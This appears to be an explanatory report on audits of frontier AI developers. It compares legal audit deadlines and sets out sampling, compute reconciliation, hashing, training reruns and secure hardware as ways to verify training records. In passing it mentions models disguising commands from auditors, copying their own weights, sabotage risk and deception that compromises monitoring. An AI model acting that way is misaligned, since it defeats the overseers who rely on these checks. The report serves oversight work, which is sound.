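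### Rules without a statutory outside audit

The EU AI Act relies on the regulator instead of a private auditor. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents a developer supplies on request are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk. It can ask for access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code.

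The Act's fixed dates set when these powers and duties begin. Developers' duties for new general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers started a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act does not require the Commission to examine every developer each year. When the Commission asks for information, it sets a deadline in the request, so it can act while a training run is still recent and allow more time for harder questions. However, a developer that attracts no attention may never be evaluated.

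The voluntary EU Code of Practice also sets regular deadlines, but mostly for documents that developers write about themselves. Signatories with the most capable models give the AI Office a safety report by the time a model enters the EU market, or shortly after in some cases. They normally update the report at least every six months while the model remains among their most capable, and they review their safety framework at least once a year. The code also calls for outside evaluators to test many of these models before release. These tests produce independent evidence about the model earlier than the Illinois audit would, but they don't check whether the developer kept its other promises.

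California has come close to requiring audits more than once. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2026. Illinois later adopted almost the same phrase, which may be why its text sets no delivery date for the audit. California did enact SB 53, a frontier law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a published framework, transparency reports at release and regular summaries of internal risk, but no outside audit. An earlier version included an audit requirement, which lawmakers removed.

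Two other California bills concern who may act as an auditor. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers that applied, and certification would have given those developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law. Neither version set a date by which frontier developers had to hire an auditor. California's voluntary system for verifying auditors could still affect audits elsewhere, because a developer hiring an auditor for Illinois might prefer one that California has already verified.

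New York's amended RAISE Act requires no outside audit either. Many of the same companies will fall under the Illinois Act, however, so New Yorkers will still be able to read their published audit reports. Those reports will show whether a developer met its duties in Illinois, which overlap with those in New York but are not identical.

The White House accord of September 2026 sets the earliest deadline for hiring auditors, 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. But the accord is voluntary, and the companies could fully keep their promise by that date without any auditor having examined a log.

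### From a training run to a published audit

Suppose a large developer finishes a forty-day training run on 1 March 2028. The run began on 21 January, after the Illinois framework duty took effect, so all of it is open to audit. On the looser reading of the Act, the developer waits until 31 December to hire its auditor. The auditor reports six months later, on 30 June 2029. The developer uses the full 30 days and publishes on 30 July, almost 17 months after the run ended.

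| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to hire the auditor | 1 March to 31 December 2028 | 305 |
| Carrying out the audit | 31 December 2028 to 30 June 2029 | 181 |
| Preparing publication | 30 June to 30 July 2029 | 30 |
| Total | 1 March 2028 to 30 July 2029 | 516 |

The longest delay comes before the audit starts. If the developer's monitoring software kept its default retention period of fifteen days, it deleted the last chip measurements of the run in the middle of March, more than nine months before the auditor arrived. A shorter limit on publication would hardly help, since publication accounts for only 30 of the 516 days. A delivery deadline three months after hiring would bring publication forward by about 90 days but would not save the chip measurements.

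The delay could legally be longer than 17 months, because the 181 days for the audit are an assumption. If the audit took a year, it would be published on 30 January 2030, almost 23 months after the run. The Act also doesn't require a developer to wait for the audit before releasing a model. If the developer released this model in June 2028 and the audit took 181 days, customers would have used the model for about 13 months before they could read the first audit covering its training.

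Under the strict reading of "annually retain", the wait is much shorter. The auditor would already be under contract on 1 January 2028, three weeks before the run began. If the audit also took six months and the auditor reported on 30 June 2028, the developer would have to publish by 30 July, five months after the run ended. The two readings therefore differ by a full year in this example. A state agency could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its interpretation before 2028, though a court would not have to follow it.

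Once the system was running, the FRONTIER Act's IVO would report sooner than an auditor on the looser Illinois timetable. If an IVO had last reported on 1 March 2028, the day the run ended, its next report would be due to the government by 1 September, six months after the run, and the developer would have to publish it by 1 October, a month later. The comparison is inexact because the IVO would judge whether the safeguards were adequate, while the Illinois auditor would check whether the developer obeyed the rules. A company could also fall under the Illinois duty without being big enough to need an IVO.

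The first IVO reports would take much longer, because their timetable depends on the date of the first licence. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027. The Under Secretary would have 180 days, until 28 August, to write the licensing rules, but would face no deadline for granting a licence. If the first IVO able to take on work received its licence on 1 January 2028, very large developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire one. The first report would be due six months after that, on 1 July 2029, and the public version on 31 July. In this example the public would wait one day longer than under the looser Illinois timetable. The delay could be shorter if a developer hired an IVO early or if officials granted licences quickly.

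### The dates compared

In the table, "None" means the law, bill or agreement sets no such date. The entries for the White House accord are based on Reuters' account.

| Rule | Trigger | Engagement deadline | Delivery deadline | Publication deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, if later | Once a year from the trigger date; the Act is unclear on whether the first contract is due on that date or within the year that follows | None | 30 days after the developer receives the report |
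| FRONTIER Act (bill): compliance audit | The bill becomes law, or a developer qualifies as large | 1 year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later; then every year | None | 30 days after the developer receives the report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): IVO assessment | The first IVO with capacity gets a licence, or a developer qualifies as very large | 1 year after that licence or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later | At least every 6 months | 30 days after the developer receives the report |
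| FRONTIER Act (bill): supplemental report | The IVO determines that an earlier finding, repair or statement no longer holds | The IVO is already in place | 7 days after the determination | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): ad hoc assessment | The Under Secretary orders one | None | None | None specific to these assessments |
| EU AI Act | The Commission requests information or decides to evaluate a model | No outside audit required | The Commission sets a date for information or access in each request | None |
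| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A model enters the EU market | No compliance audit; outside evaluators test many models before release | The developer's own report is due by market entry, with updates normally at least every 6 months for its most capable models | None for the full report |
| California's SB 53 | No audit required | None | None | None |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2025 versions) | A developer applies for certification (SB 813), or another state law requires an audit (AB 1405) | None | None | None |
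| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No audit required | None | None | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company signed in September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | None | None |

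## How an auditor tests a training record

Hiring an auditor on time achieves little unless the auditor knows what to test and how. Brundage and colleagues note that frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria detailed enough to follow, so early auditors will probably adapt the procedure for auditing company accounts. The auditor defines the claim to be tested, lists the records that should exist, looks for missing ones, tests a sample for accuracy, compares the results with outside sources, interviews staff and reaches a conclusion.

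To see how these steps fit together, suppose a developer trains a model on 40,000 chips for 90 days, from 1 March to 29 May. The developer claims that the run used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, just under the legal threshold, and that staff reviewed every alert from its monitoring software within a day. In its safety framework, it also promises to test for dangerous abilities each time a run has used another 10²⁵ operations.

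### Fixing the claim and listing the records

The auditor starts by restating each claim so that evidence could contradict it. "Our monitoring was effective" is too vague to test, but a single alert left unread for a week would disprove "staff reviewed every alert within a day". The auditor also decides in advance how large an error would matter. If the true compute figure were 5 per cent higher than the developer's, the run would still be below the threshold, but at 12 per cent higher it would be above it. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, measures and criteria before anyone knows the results, as scientists do when they register a study. This prevents the auditor from adjusting the test to suit the findings.

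Even an accurate record may be too weak to support the claim. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest extra tools. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who saw a 1 per cent chance and one who saw a 45 per cent chance would both have chosen it, so even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low.

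The auditor next lists the records that should exist, based on the claim, the framework and how the systems operate. The developer's index is a poor starting point because it may omit the same records that are missing from the files. In the example, a run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations should have produced nine sets of safety test results. If the software numbers each training step, the log should contain every number. Alerts covering 90 days should include some from weekends.

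### Tracing in both directions

An auditor can start from an entry in a log and look for evidence that the event happened, or start from an event and look for its entry. Accountants call the first vouching and the second tracing. Vouching finds entries that are false, misdated or exaggerated, and tracing finds omissions.

Suppose the developer keeps a register of 500 alerts and when staff reviewed each one. The auditor picks 50 entries and finds the original alert and the engineer's reply for each. This suggests that the register is accurate, but it can't reveal alerts that nobody entered. The auditor also takes 50 alerts from the service that pages engineers and looks for each one in the register. If four are missing, the developer can't use the register to show that staff reviewed every alert.

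METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports contain an example of each kind of error. Anthropic had written that none of the survey's participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five of the sixteen had at first given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the published sentence was inaccurate. Comparing that sentence with the individual answers exposed the error, but METR received only summaries of the follow-ups, so the check depended partly on Anthropic's candour.

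The other example is an omission. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that Anthropic told METR the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the environments. An auditor reading only the completed scans would have missed this, because finding it requires checking that every environment on the full list has a result. Anthropic's staff made a basic check of the unscanned environments, which substantially reduced METR's concern.

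Tracing works only if the auditor can find a list of events that the people who wrote the log did not compile, such as paging records, repair tickets or customer complaints. An employee's memory may be the only evidence of events that left no such trace, so Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and even payments to them.

### How many entries to check

Auditors rarely have time to read a whole log, so they check a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of the entries is wrong. The chance that any one entry is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* entries are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one wrong entry is therefore:

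1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, an auditor who checks 299 entries has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong entry. With 60 checks, the chance falls to about 45 per cent.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance of finding one in 60 checks | In 299 checks | In 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

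A tight delivery deadline limits how many entries an auditor can check. If each check takes half an hour, 299 checks take one person about four weeks and 60 checks take less than one. An auditor with a week left can do the 60 and, if all are clean, truthfully write "we found no errors", the same words that would follow 299 clean checks. But after 60 clean checks, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 4.9 per cent of the entries are wrong, which allows almost 4,900 errors in a log of 100,000 entries. Readers can't tell the two results apart unless the report gives the sample size.

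The formula assumes that the auditor chooses entries at random and recognises every wrong entry they examine. If the developer picks the sample, the formula does not apply. If the auditor notices only half of the errors examined, which is plausible when a model has disguised its commands, the chance of finding an error in 299 checks falls from 95 per cent to 78 per cent.

Random sampling is also unlikely to find a single disastrous event. If one transcript out of ten million shows a model copying its own weights, 299 random checks have about a 0.003 per cent chance of including it. Auditors therefore add a targeted sample, such as every manual change to the settings and every transcript that triggered an alert. They can't use the formula to generalise from those results, because they chose the entries for being unusual.

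No sample, however large, will reveal an event that was never logged, such as anything that happened in the six missing days of the forty-day run.

### Reconciling the computing power

To look for missing training, the auditor can compare the log's total with what the chips could have done. Accountants do something similar when they check a company's cash records against its bank statements. The estimate multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run in seconds and the utilisation, which is the share of the top speed that the chips actually reached on average. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so with chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and a utilisation of 40 per cent:

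40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.40 ≈ 1.24 × 10²⁶ operations

The developer's log records 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations. That leaves about 28 per cent of the estimated computation unexplained, as much as the whole cluster would do in 25 days. The run is below the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations according to the log, but above it according to the estimate. The framework required nine safety tests at the developer's figure and twelve at the estimated one.

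Utilisation is the least certain number in this calculation, especially if the monitoring software has already deleted its measurements and the auditor must infer it from similar runs. The auditor should therefore try other values. At 35 per cent, the estimate is 1.09 × 10²⁶, which still exceeds the threshold and leaves a gap of about 17 per cent between the estimate and the log. The log would be right only if utilisation averaged about 29 per cent, and the run crosses the threshold at anything above about 32 per cent. The auditor can therefore settle the legal point with good evidence that the average was above or below 32 per cent, even without an exact figure.

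A gap like this can have causes other than a hidden training run. Some of the chips may have been broken, idle while waiting for data, or used for other projects. The two totals may also include different operations. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which can raise the work from about six operations per weight per token to eight. If the log leaves out the repeated work and the chip measurements include it, the log's 0.9 × 10²⁶ corresponds to 1.2 × 10²⁶ on the chips, which explains most of the gap. The auditor would then have to establish which total counts under the law.

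Sources outside the training team's control help the auditor choose between these explanations. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's invoices show how many it paid for and when. If it owns them, the electricity company's bills show whether they were busy. At an illustrative 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 40,000 chips working for 90 days would use about 121 gigawatt-hours. If they had stood idle for 25 of those days, the bill would be noticeably lower. But electricity bills can't show what the chips were working on, so the auditor still needs the scheduler's job records to rule out work on a second model.

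Brundage and colleagues call this kind of work compute accounting. They suggest that a company that cannot account for its computing power may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor. They consider the work technically difficult, and expect auditors at lower levels of assurance to take most claims about computing power on trust. Even a perfect reconciliation would miss acts that need almost no computing power. Their examples are an engineer switching off a safety feature and someone carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

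### Interviews and the conclusion

Auditors learn most from interviews when they already know where the gaps are. In the example, the auditor could ask the engineers who ran the cluster about the unexplained 25 days' worth of work, and question them separately so that they can't coordinate their answers. If one remembers a cooling fault in April, repair tickets should confirm it. Interviews can also reveal undocumented habits, such as staff closing alerts in batches on a Friday without reading them.

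The choice of whom to question can bias the results. In its survey, Anthropic followed up with employees whose first answers implied higher risk. METR thought this could push answers towards lower risk, although it had no reason to believe Anthropic had applied strong pressure. An auditor can reduce the bias by also questioning a random sample of people who gave reassuring answers.

Before signing, the auditor normally shows the developer a draft so that the developer can correct factual errors. This also lets the developer argue for a more favorable conclusion, which is why Brundage and colleagues want its objections kept on file. METR handled the problem by publishing two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one of the version it first received and one of Anthropic's revision. Readers can compare them to see which two significant and six minor criticisms the second review dropped.

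The auditor then compares the evidence with the claim as it was fixed at the start. If chip measurements in the example show an average utilisation of 38 per cent, and the law counts all the work the chips did, the developer's claim is false. If the measurements no longer exist and the interviews explain only part of the gap, the auditor can't confirm the claim and has to choose one of the formal opinions auditors use when evidence is missing.

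### How much assurance an audit can give

An auditor's time and access determine how many of these steps are possible. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with the auditor having more access at each successive level.

| Level | Time | Evidence | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of the model through an API; some internal documents; the company's written statements about training | Three weeks of testing found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs |
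| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Samples of training and test logs; records of how the company allocated its chips; decision and incident records; interviews | The company ran its safety tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine any decision | The company made no undisclosed run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
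| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to evade them | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks |

An auditor at level 1 could not reconcile the computing power in the example, because the only evidence about training would be the developer's own statements. At level 2, the auditor would have the chip records and could find the 28 per cent gap, but would still be assuming that the developer had disclosed all of its clusters. Only level 3 is meant to test that assumption.

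The Illinois auditor must determine whether a developer "substantially complied" with its duties. Judging how a company behaved requires the decision records and interviews of level 2. A law that gave the auditor four weeks would in practice limit the audit to level 1, even if it granted more access. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of that year if companies invested in it. They were unsure when level 3 and level 4 would follow, but suggested possibly early 2027 and possibly late 2027. They also estimated, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, so time, access and expertise are more likely than money to limit these audits.

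### The access that outside reviewers have had

Outside reviews of developers' risk reports are the closest existing practice to these audits, although they mostly test arguments about danger rather than compliance with a law. METR has done much of this work. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of its models committing sabotage. According to METR (2025), Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits at level 1.

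METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report over three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March 2026. It saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. The review of the report on automated research took about seven weeks. Anthropic could veto publication of either review but didn't.

METR agreed with the main conclusion of both reports, but relied partly on evidence from outside them. By the time it finished, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident. An auditor whose report is due before a model's release can't wait for such evidence. On automated research, METR believed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it.

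METR had more editorial freedom in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its private information. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with developers. Readers therefore can't assume that METR found nothing wrong where the report makes no criticism.

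The depth of access still varied widely in autumn 2026, even with the same reviewer and developer. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

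Few outsiders can check that estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers speed up. METR's access did give it grounds to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

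### Too few standards and too few auditors

Critics of audit mandates object that accepted standards and qualified auditors are scarce. The existing standards mainly cover the terms on which evaluators work. One of them, AEF-1, deals with independence, access and transparency, according to a METR progress report (2025). An auditor still needs to know how many log entries to test and how large a gap in the compute figures to accept. If two auditors decide these points differently, one developer could pass and another fail on the same evidence. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were still urging California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

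The organisations doing this work are small. AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded to promote independent AI audits, was raising $13 million to pay for 14 staff when it launched, according to The Decoder. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers, and METR accepts no payment for the work. If ten developers each needed six auditors for six months every year, the audits would take 30 person-years of skilled work annually, about twice what AVERI's planned staff could supply.

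Independence rules further reduce the number of eligible auditors, because many people with the right expertise own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. They also warn that auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, since one lawsuit could cost far more than the fee.

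Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, answers that the technology changes too quickly to wait for perfect rules. It supports the FRONTIER Act, under which the government licenses competing IVOs, lets them improve their methods, and revokes the licence of any whose work fails in practice. Competition might well produce better methods, but the government may not discover that an IVO's work was poor until an inadequately protected model is already in use. The threat of losing a licence also would not train new auditors before the first deadline.

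Brundage and colleagues propose building audit capacity directly. Large professional firms could work with AI specialists, universities could supply trained researchers, and an accreditation scheme could certify different skills. Their reply is more convincing because much of the procedure is ordinary audit work. An accountant can match invoices to job records, find missing numbers in a sequence and draw a random sample without knowing how to train a model. AI specialists, who are scarce, could then concentrate on reading transcripts and judging whether a safety test was sound.

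They also want policymakers to set up a nonprofit organisation to audit the auditors under government-approved standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The new organisation could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and see whether the conclusions match. Such a check might be impossible under the Illinois Act, because nobody has to keep the logs the first auditor used.

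## Proving records with cryptography and hardware

A second auditor can repeat the first one's work only if the logs still exist and nobody has changed them. A retention duty requires the developer to keep the logs, and cryptography can show whether anyone has altered them. Other methods test whether the training happened as the logs describe, and almost all of these methods depend on evidence the developer must capture during the run.

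### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the hash is 32 bytes long whether the file holds one line or seven terabytes. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An auditor who holds only the hash of a log can therefore check later whether the developer's copy is unchanged.

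Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D, and H stands for the hash function. In a hash chain, the software hashes each entry together with the previous result:

- h₁ = H(A)
- h₂ = H(h₁, B)
- h₃ = H(h₂, C)
- h₄ = H(h₃, D)

If someone changes B, h₂ changes, and so do h₃ and h₄. Anyone who holds h₄ can detect a change to any entry or to the order of the entries. But to confirm that B belongs to the log, the auditor also needs h₁, C and D. For an early entry in a log of a million entries, the auditor would have to work through almost the whole log.

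A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs:

- left = H(H(A), H(B))
- right = H(H(C), H(D))
- root = H(left, right)

To prove that B belongs to the log, the developer supplies B, H(A) and the "right" hash. The auditor hashes B, combines the result with H(A) to get "left", and combines that with "right" to get the root. A log of four entries requires two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for one entry in a log of about a million (2²⁰) therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The developer doesn't have to show the auditor any other entry.

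### Lodging the root in good time

A developer that keeps the root to itself can alter an entry, recalculate the tree in a few minutes and present the new root as the original. The log becomes tamper-evident only when an outsider, such as a regulator, a timestamping service or a public ledger, holds a copy of the root that the developer can't replace. The root reveals almost nothing about the log, so developers can't easily object that sharing it would expose trade secrets.

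If something goes wrong on day 10 of a forty-day run, a developer that lodges a root every night has less than a day to remove the record of it unnoticed, while one that lodges a single root at the end has a month. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying the training of scientific models, has the trainer put a root on a ledger after every epoch, or full pass through the data. Large language models may be trained on most of their data only once, so a frontier developer would need a fixed interval such as a day.

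Regular lodging can also expose a gap while there is still time to investigate it. If the nightly roots stop arriving, the recipient can ask why the next day, when the chip measurements from the first missed day still exist even if they are set to be deleted after fifteen days. This would work even if the developer didn't hire an auditor until December.

A match with the lodged root proves that an entry has not changed since the developer lodged the root, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. In the Hugging Face case, hashing the transcripts would have preserved the agents' disguised commands exactly as written. Hashing also can't reveal an event that the software never logged. A developer could lodge roots for two versions of a log and later produce the more convenient one, unless the recipient accepts only one root for each period. Nobody can rebuild a deleted log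 from its root, so lodging roots doesn't replace a duty to retain the logs.

### Rerunning parts of the training

An auditor can check whether the records are true by repeating some of the work they describe. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic method. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the settings, the order in which the model saw the data, and hashes of that data. The auditor first checks that the starting weights look random in the way the trainer claims, or that they come with their own proof. The auditor then finds the pairs of neighbouring checkpoints with the largest changes in weights and reruns the training from the first checkpoint in each pair to the second. The run passes if each result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint.

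The auditor has to allow some difference between a rerun and the original because training never repeats exactly. When Jia and colleagues fully retrained a small image classifier with the same starting weights and data order, the result was about 95 per cent as far from the original as an independently trained model. When they repeated single steps, the difference was only about 0.1 per cent. Reruns therefore have to be short, which means saving more checkpoints.

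The largest model they tested was ResNet-50, an image classifier with roughly 23 million weights. The cost of an audit depends on how many checkpoints the developer stores and how much training the auditor repeats. For the forty-day frontier run with hourly checkpoints, rerunning ten of the 960 segments would take 720,000 chip-hours, or about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. That is about 1 per cent of the run's cost, but the auditor would need 72,000 chips for ten hours and would probably have to use the developer's. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, ten segments chosen at random would have only a 40 per cent chance of including a false one.

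Researchers have since shown that proofs from some early schemes of this kind could be forged. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists security against cheating and scaling to larger training runs as unsolved problems.

*SciCheck* reduces how much the trainer must store. The trainer lodges the root for an epoch, then keeps only the segments selected by a random number generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. For the frontier run, lodging a root daily and drawing one hourly segment each day would require about 500 terabytes of storage by the end, instead of the 6.7 petabytes needed to keep every checkpoint. The developer would not know in advance which segments to prepare for inspection, and the draw would not have to wait for an auditor.

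### Checking which data produced the model

Rerunning every segment would cost as much as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test cheap enough to apply to the whole run. The trainer hands over the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The test uses a pattern they found in language models, which predict a passage unusually well just after training on it and then gradually forget it. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define:

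memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

The loss is a number that falls as the model's predictions improve. Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.0 at two neighbouring checkpoints. If the loss on one passage is 3.0 at the first checkpoint and 2.8 at the second, its memorisation rises from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on it between the two. The auditor repeats this for a sample of passages from each segment. If the expected rise is missing, the auditor marks the segment for a rerun.

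The trainer also has to calculate the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, from hashes of the data before training starts. Changing even one character of the data would then produce a completely different order, so a trainer who later claimed to have used other data would have to claim an order that doesn't fit the checkpoints.

With a 1 per cent sample of the data, these tests use 1.3 per cent as much computing power as the original run, not counting reruns. Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and also examined published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion. The pattern became clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for use on frontier models. But the tests miss small amounts of undisclosed data, and a few documents may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. The method also doesn't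 apply to reinforcement learning, because the trainer can't calculate a seed from data the model hasn't generated yet.

### Making a rerun match exactly

If an auditor allows for small differences between runs, a dishonest trainer may be able to hide a small change among them. The differences come largely from rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. If a chip keeps three digits of every number, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different types of chip add them in different orders.

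Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, have the trainer calculate with extra digits and round after each intermediate result. When a result is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer's software logs which way it rounded, and the auditor's software copies the choice. The auditor repeats the entire run, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of the checkpoints and compares its root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the two sides search down the tree for the first checkpoint that doesn't match, which takes at most ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints.

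The method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The largest model Srivastava and colleagues tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, which they trained further on Shakespeare. For the frontier run, an auditor would have to spend at least another $138 million on chips.

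In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the differences altogether in a much larger run. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that performs every calculation in a fixed order on any supported machine. An auditor can start from a published checkpoint, replay a step on one ordinary computer and check that the hash matches. Because a full replay would take one computer too long, many volunteers can each check a few steps. Training the model, which has 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens took 48 chips about 28 days.

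On the full cluster, the software processed about 217,000 tokens a second, compared with 1.14 million for standard software training the same design. Hashing the model after every step cut the speed further, to 169,000. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by doing that work on the training chips. The remaining fivefold slowdown would still stretch a forty-day frontier run to 200 days, or require about five times as many chips. A run at the legal threshold would also use about 26,000 times as much computation as training *OPEN-1B* did, counting six operations per weight per token.

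### Zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who reruns training has to see the developer's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer publishes the training procedure and commits to the data and final weights by submitting values that work like hashes of them. The developer's software then turns the run's arithmetic into equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The auditor's software can check this proof. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), such proofs can hide the data but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

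Producing the proof takes too long for a large model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per training step for Kaizen, a system its developers tested on the image classifier VGG-11. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for a simplified version of VGG-11 with 10 million weights. At 15 minutes a step, proving the 80,957 steps of *OPEN-1B* would take more than two years, even if each step took no longer for a model over 100 times larger.

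Liang and colleagues therefore have the trainer prove only what score the finished weights achieve on a test text. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit it. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These timings come from separate tests of the operations, so a complete proof could take longer. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that a developer's test score belongs to the version it released, but not to learn how the developer trained that version.

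### Signed reports from secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that keeps programs and data safe even from whoever operates the machine. When a program starts there, the chip calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The auditor compares this hash with the expected one, a step *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for Nvidia's chips. If they match, the auditor knows the agreed program started on a genuine chip with its protections switched on.

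This technology already suits tests of a finished model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the model and a safety benchmark run inside the protected environment, and the result goes to a public log with the signed report. That system could not split a model across several graphics chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still described the technology as better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to full frontier training runs.

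The newest chips remove part of that limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes protection that also covers the links between chips in a single system. Eight Blackwell chips together have roughly 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the example model's one terabyte of weights.

A frontier run, however, uses thousands of such systems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted report from one chip may give auditors too little information about a run on many, and that the encryption could slow the chips down. The auditor would need reports from the whole cluster and evidence that the developer used no other cluster. Srivastava and colleagues add that the guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. A signed report identifies the software but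 can't show that the developer fed it genuine data.

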